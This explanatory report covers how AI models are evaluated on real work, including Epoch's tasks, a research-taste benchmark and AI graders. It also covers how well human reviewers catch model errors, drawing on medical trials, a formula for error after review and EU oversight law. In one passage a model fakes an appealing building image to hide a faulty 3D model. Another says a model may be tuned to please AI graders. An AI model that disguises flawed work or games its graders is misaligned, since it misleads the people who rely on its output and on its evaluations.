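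Epoch found a similar weakness when it tested whether models could do a whole research project. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. The agents were compared with only one paper, which might be an unfair standard if that paper was very good.

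### A tie and a 17-point gap

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but they are 17 points apart at Epoch's own work.

The way the index works makes this less surprising. It rests on a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. In its basic form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

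score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 1 and the model's capability exceeds the difficulty by 2, the expected score is 88%. If the two are equal, it is 50%. The statisticians choose the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores.

Two models with the same C have the same expected score on every benchmark. The method treats any other difference between them as noise, even if one is really better at competition mathematics and the other at research design. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can mark, so the index mainly reflects that kind of work. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* compares models with people on the same scale, and warns that a model at the level of a "domain expert"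 is as accurate as experts on a particular set of closed questions but doesn't necessarily exceed them at everything.

The October round had a smaller mismatch in the same direction. Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, but the two were level on Epoch's tasks.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 on other tests of work, according to IBTimes UK. Astra scored 5.5 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments, and passed legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate. The Agents' Last Exam comparison was uneven, because Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, and Astra ran at a lower reasoning setting. Even so, Epoch's result doesn't establish that Fable is better at work in general, since it covers only one research group's work, as judged by that group.

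Scores may also depend on who does the grading. Zvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is especially good at producing work that AI graders score highly, which would help it on tests graded by AI but not on those graded by Epoch's staff. The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how inaccurate AI graders can be. Its human evaluators judge whether an AI's work on 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, is at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the researchers tried AI judges, their scores were almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8. The true rates were 6.3% and 8.3%, so the AI judges would have put both at around 20%.

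They ranked the models correctly, but an employer deciding whether to hand over the work needs to know the actual rate. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose three-dimensional model was faulty. A judge could notice the fault only by opening the file in the right software and inspecting the shapes, and current agents are bad at using such software.

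### What 11 tasks can show

Epoch's test is small. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two leading models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average gap would then have a standard error of 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points, and a 17-point difference would be hard to attribute to chance. If the standard deviation were 40 points, the standard error would be about 12, and chance could reasonably explain the difference. Giving models one attempt per task makes a large spread more likely, because models that succeed in one run often fail in the next.

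The finding that no model met the standard on any task is less sensitive to luck, but it depends on which tasks are in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing it was sensible for a test meant to track progress, but it means the finding covers only tasks that models can't yet do. Models would score better if the test included everything Epoch does.

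Epoch's staff graded the work by their own standards, which they can apply better than any outside expert. Someone who has designed Epoch's charts for years can see at once that one is too crowded, but might also mark down a good chart for being unlike their own. It would help to include some work by people outside Epoch and have the staff grade everything without knowing who produced it. If a capable outsider also scored 65%, the test would be measuring familiarity with Epoch as much as ability.

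The models in the later rounds also had one attempt and nobody to ask, whereas Ho says he usually receives plenty of helpful comments on his own drafts. This setup is the right test of whether Epoch can do without a person, but a poor test of how useful a model is to someone who works alongside it. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements may save that person time, or it may take longer to repair than to rewrite.

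In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a larger test, in which models had to sort through thousands of untidy files, and the result was even starker. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements.

### Choosing between research proposals

Epoch's staff could at least compare a chart with one they would publish. But when a researcher has to choose between two experiments, nobody knows the right choice at the time, and perhaps nobody ever will, because only one may be run.

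Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement at Anthropic with a benchmark called *TASTE*. It has 92 pairs of proposals for research on AI safety, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers estimated that a human expert would agree 77% of the time.

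With 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 correct choices. A single model that guessed would do that well roughly 4% of the time, but this score was the best of several models' scores. If ten models all guessed, the chance that at least one would get 55 or more right is about one in three. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model had any of the judgement TASTE measures, and fairly strong evidence that it had less than the experts.

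In November Sarah Wang ran the test again with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. Zvi explains in *AI #195* that these are the results after removing a shortcut, and that without it scores have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models. A shortcut is anything that correlates with the right answer without being the reason for it. For example, if experts happened to prefer the longer proposal in most pairs, a model could score well by picking the longer one.

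A score below chance is odd, because a model that knew nothing would average 50%. A model can reliably score below that only if it prefers something the experts dislike. Zvi suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research and that the "right" answers are a matter of opinion. The experts' own score of 77% gives this some support, since they would disagree with the official choice on nearly a quarter of the pairs. But the test is small enough for luck to matter here too. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the score fell to about 40%.

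If a model's choices reflect a different philosophy rather than bad judgement, the model should choose the same proposal when someone swaps the order of the pair or rewords it, and should be able to give reasons that apply to other pairs. The best evidence would come from carrying out both proposals and comparing what people learned from them. That could take months for each pair, and researchers might still disagree about which result was more valuable.

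### Who should write the test

In *LegalBench* (2023), Guha and colleagues argue that lawyers should have a large part in deciding what legal benchmarks ask and which answers count as good, because a test built without them may measure skills that no lawyer needs. They assembled 162 tasks, many designed by legal professionals, and sorted them by the kind of reasoning required, such as spotting an issue, recalling a rule or applying it to the facts. These categories also gave lawyers and engineers a common vocabulary. Lawyers can test the claim that a model recalls rules well but applies them badly, whereas "the model is good at law" is too vague to check.

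The argument is good, and it applies outside law. An engineer might have given Astra full marks for a pilot experiment that ran without crashing. Companies that sell models or AI products also write many of the tests. They often employ experts, but they have an interest in the results.

But expertise doesn't remove the other difficulties. Most of the tasks in *LegalBench* pair a short text with a definite answer, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, because a program has to mark them. Experts also make mistakes in answer keys, as the government lawyers did when they missed provisions on unemployment insurance that a research tool then found. On questions like those in TASTE, the result may depend on which experts are chosen.

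The council can avoid some of these problems by writing its own test. It could have the model answer fifty old letters about flood grants, then ask staff who handle such letters to mark the model's replies and their colleagues' replies without knowing which are which. Fifty letters are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in a thousand. But the council would still learn more about how the model handles its own post than it did from the 200 multiple-choice questions, as long as nobody publishes the test where it could end up in the next model's training data.

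## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most plans for using language models in serious work include a human reviewer, such as a council employee who approves each model-written letter before it goes out. The assumption is that a competent reviewer will notice when the output is wrong. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in medicine, by giving doctors a model's advice and recording what they did with it. In some trials they made part of the advice wrong on purpose, because a model that is nearly always right gives doctors few errors to catch.

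The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that this bias causes. A doctor may prescribe an unsuitable drug because the software suggested it, or overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because the software gave no warning.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate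 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case they affected. The doctors did not have to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

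Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

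Both results come from comparing wrong advice with correct advice, so neither shows that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below the baseline without advice.

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a good model's would be, so we can't use the results to estimate how much harm automation bias does in practice. The experiments do show that doctors miss many errors even when errors are common. A doctor who gets wrong advice in one case out of 200 has less reason to be suspicious and might miss a larger share of the errors.

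*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a second trial with planted errors, and it tested a way to help doctors spot them. The 72 doctors, all with AI training, received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases again contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each piece of advice. The ratings averaged the verdicts of three models from different families. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both kinds of cue together, so we can't tell which worked. The traffic light also wouldn't help with an error that all the models shared.

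### Good advice, often ignored

Relying on a model improves care when the model is right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. A customised GPT-4 and the doctor each assessed the case, and the system then wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Doctors scored 75% with conventional references, 82% when they saw the model's opinion after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it. Among doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the model, but fell in 8%.

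Simply giving doctors access to a model has worked less well. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used the same cases and ordinary GPT-4. Doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% for those without it, and epocrates reports that the model alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a follow-up on choosing treatments, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer and did not necessarily beat GPT-4 alone. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, unaided doctors completed the whole task successfully in 0.8% of cases, doctors with the model in 10.0% and the model alone in 21.3%. The model clearly helped the doctors, but they improved by less than half as much as they would have by matching its results.

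A large trial in Kenya suggests how that happens. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. About half of them used a system in which a model reviewed their notes and raised a red alert if something seemed wrong or harmful. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' decision on whether to follow the advice was justified only 28% of the time.

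This was nearly the opposite of automation bias. Some of the clinicians may have had reasons that the notes didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test, but such reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the 72% of decisions that the experts faulted.

The clinicians with the model wrote better notes and treatment plans. The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the model, but it was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits to the same chain of clinics, had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the system. Several of its researchers worked for the chain. Both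 results can be right, because most primary care patients recover even if their treatment isn't ideal, which makes an effect on their health hard to detect.

### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

Results outside medicine are similar. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

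The combination beat both partners when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. Someone who can identify most birds will notice when the AI calls a gull a tern. But people who score 55% at telling real reviews from fake ones, when guessing would presumably score 50%, have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

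*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely new experiments. By October it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted ones), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*, and its researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the agreement between two largely separate sets of studies is good evidence that the pattern is real.

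The comparison with the better partner is demanding, because nobody knows for certain beforehand which partner will be better at a new task. But it is the right comparison for deciding whether a reviewer makes a system more accurate. The results also vary widely, so an average across hundreds of tasks is weak evidence about any one office.

### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can affect accuracy in two ways, by correcting the model's errors and by changing answers that were right. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

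final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the council's reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct replies, which sounds respectable.

| Model's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 4.85% |
| 1% | 3.37% |
| 0.1% | 3.04% |

Review halves the errors of a poor model, makes almost no difference at 5%, and more than triples the errors of a model that is wrong 1% of the time. It improves accuracy only if the errors caught outnumber the errors introduced, so that ec > (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives

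e > f / (c + f)

which is 4.8% for this reviewer. As the model's error rate approaches zero, the final error rate approaches f, and the reviewer's own mistakes are nearly all that remain. To improve a model with a 1% error rate, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors could spoil no more than about one correct reply in 165.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 46 skin doctors answered multiple-choice questions, looked at a model's answer and its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. We can calculate e, c and f from the published counts by treating the doctors as reviewers. The model gave them 736 answers, of which 92 were wrong, so e was 12.5%. The doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those 92 cases, so c was 34%. They ended up wrong on 67 of the 644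 questions the model got right, so f was 10.4%. The formula gives a final error rate of 17.4%, which matches the doctors' final accuracy of 82.6%.

Doctors using the model were therefore more accurate than doctors working alone, but less accurate than the model alone. The first comparison matters to a hospital where a doctor must decide anyway, and the second to anyone who proposes adding a doctor to make the model's answers more accurate.

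c may have been so low because the doctor's own first answer had also been wrong in 44 of the 92 cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers fail on different cases, and suggests that hospitals audit the overlap. The overlap can be considerable. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 consultations with a simulated patient. The assistant, from a company that employs one of the researchers, raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of its leading suggestions 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see them, and 38.8% of the time if not. Much of what looks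 like blind acceptance may therefore be the doctor and the assistant independently making the same mistake, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer in the table introduces about five errors for each one caught. Review would still be worthwhile if the errors caught were more than five times as harmful as those introduced. For example, an employee who stops the council from telling someone to return to an unsafe house does more good than harm, even if they add some clumsy wording elsewhere.

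c and f will also change as models improve. The remaining errors will tend to be subtler, and a reviewer who has approved 300 correct replies in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. Both effects lower c. The reviewer may also defer to the model more, which lowers f and makes review less harmful but also less useful. We would need to measure the reviewer again before applying the table to a better model.

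### Designs meant to help

Links to the passages that support an answer should make errors easier for the reviewer to catch. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out. Confirming that a quotation appears in a court decision is easy in this sense, but judging whether a textbook passage settles a diagnosis may not be.

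The skin doctors had such links, and how they judged the sources made a large difference to whether they resisted wrong advice. When a doctor started with the right answer and the model was wrong, the doctor resisted the model's advice in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The links were still informative, because the model was right about 93% of the time when most of the doctors rating an answer found a supporting source, and 66% of the time otherwise. But a doctor can abandon a right answer because a source appears to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so some of the difference may be due to the questions. A wrong answer with a convincing source is probably harder to reject for other reasons too.

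Reviewers can also record their own opinion before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Everett and colleagues found no overall advantage, however, and doctors who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model was usually right, so doctors gave better answers when it influenced them more.

In the same trial, when the doctor answered first, the model could read that answer before giving an opinion that was meant to be independent. In 14 of 29 sampled cases, the model's opinion included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. When the model went first, all three matched in 1 of 29 cases. Software that asks a model for an independent opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's view from the model, as well as the model's view from the doctor.

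Where an occasional error is tolerable, the council could check a random sample of replies and send the rest unread. If staff check 300 replies and find no errors, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all replies contain errors they would notice. This follows a rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size. If staff notice only 60% of errors, the limit on the true rate is closer to 1.7%. Sampling doesn't help the people who receive the wrong replies, but it shows whether the system is getting worse. The council could also give reviewers some replies with known errors, as the medical researchers did, to measure how many they catch. It would have to remove those replies before they were sent.

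Models can also pass uncertain cases to a person. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) surveys the technical literature on this approach, which is called "learning to defer". It works only if the cases the model passes on are more likely than the rest to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 replies contain 50 errors, and the reviewer from the table checks only the 200 that the model passes on. If those 200 include 40 of the errors, the reviewer corrects 24 and introduces about five, which leaves about 31. Reviewing all 1,000 would leave about 49. If the 200 were no more likely than the rest to be wrong, about 50 errors would remain, the same as with no review.

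Disagreement between a person and a model can instead indicate which items need a second reviewer. In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (2024), Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues tested this on the appraisal of medical research, which normally requires two people. One person and one model rated each item separately, and a second person was needed only where they disagreed. On a reporting checklist, 25–35% of items went to the second person, and 89–96% of the agreed ratings matched the verdict two people had reached together. On a harder scale, which rates how closely a trial resembles ordinary care, more than 70% of items did, so the method saved little work. The models were weak by today's standards, and better ones might agree with a competent person more often.

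*AutoAnalysis* found that results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense. An employee who phones an applicant to ask when the flood happened adds information the model lacked, while one who rereads the model's letter has only the same file, which they could also misread.

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts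 on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the training, authority and support they need.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education, policing and the administration of justice.
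- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The rules may not apply at all to a doctor who consults an ordinary chatbot, as in the Pakistani trial, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose for which its provider sells it.

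Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

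Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a council employee really considers each application. Under European regulators' guidance, the decision still counts as automated if the employee approves whatever the model recommends, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it. The EU's highest court went further in 2023, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

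### Can a rule make people good at oversight?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. Green claimed that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they both defer to algorithms and override them at the wrong times. Green also claimed that the policies then legitimise the use of flawed systems, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of showing that the system is fit for use. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line employee who had little chance of preventing it.

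The medical trials support the first claim well. Doctors in Pakistan accepted wrong advice despite their training, and clinicians in Kenya ignored advice that was mostly right. Article 22 supports the second claim, because an agency can avoid its restrictions by adding a reviewer. If that reviewer has real authority but rarely catches errors, applicants lose their rights under Article 22 and gain little in return.

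The AI Act is arguably more realistic than the policies Green reviewed, since it mentions automation bias and requires both the design and the working conditions to support oversight. But people can know about a bias and still be swayed by it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for when oversight counts as effective. Without one, an organisation could meet the rule on paper by providing only a training course and a stop button.

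Johann Laux, of the University of Oxford, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that individual overseers will fail, for example by making decisions collectively and limiting how long anyone serves. This is how we treat juries and auditors, whom nobody expects to be free of bias. This approach would suit a national benefits system better than a clinic with one doctor on duty.

A third reply is that poor oversight may be better than none. The people who classified birds were far from perfect and still cut the AI's error rate from 27% to 10%. But Green would require agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to submit both to public review, rather than simply removing people. That seems the strongest part of the argument, and the trials show that it is practical, because anyone can plant errors in six cases and count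 how many a reviewer catches.

Green was mainly concerned that human review makes bad algorithms seem legitimate. Better models create the opposite problem, in which a rule written to protect people requires an organisation to let a less accurate reviewer overrule a more accurate system. Medical Economics reports the argument that doctors who supervise AI may soon make care worse for patients. On accuracy alone, that could be right for some tasks.

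### Answering for a decision and contesting it

Accountability is another reason to involve a person. Someone who has been refused a flood grant may want an official to take responsibility for the refusal, explain it, and face consequences if it was careless. A reviewer can serve this purpose even without lowering the error rate, provided that they had the time, information and power to decide otherwise. Without these, naming a reviewer only gives the council someone to blame. Lawyers who signed filings they hadn't read were rightly held responsible because they could have read them, but an employee with ten seconds per letter doesn't have time to check it properly.

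These two purposes call for different tests, because a reviewer could pass either one and fail the other. The council should measure e, c and f to find out whether review improves accuracy. To find out whether review provides accountability, the council should ask whether reviewers ever overrule the model, whether a manager penalises them for being slow, and whether an applicant can learn who decided and why.

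The right to contest a decision is also separate, because the applicant starts the process and can bring facts that were never in the file. The council may not learn that the woman who applied two days late was in hospital unless someone lets her say so. The person who hears her needs the power to change the decision, and preferably shouldn't be the person who approved it.

Human review is also most likely to improve accuracy on contested decisions, because people appeal more often when something has gone wrong. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and 100 (1%) are wrong. If the reviewer from the table checked all 10,000, the number of errors would rise to 337. If the same reviewer checked only 300 appealed decisions, 60 of which were wrong, they would correct 36 errors and introduce about seven, leaving 71 in all. New evidence from the applicants should reduce that number further.

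Appeals can't replace other checks, though. People who are ill, busy or unsure of their rights may accept a wrong refusal, and hardly anyone appeals against a grant they shouldn't have received. To find those errors, the council would have to check some of the decisions that nobody appealed against.
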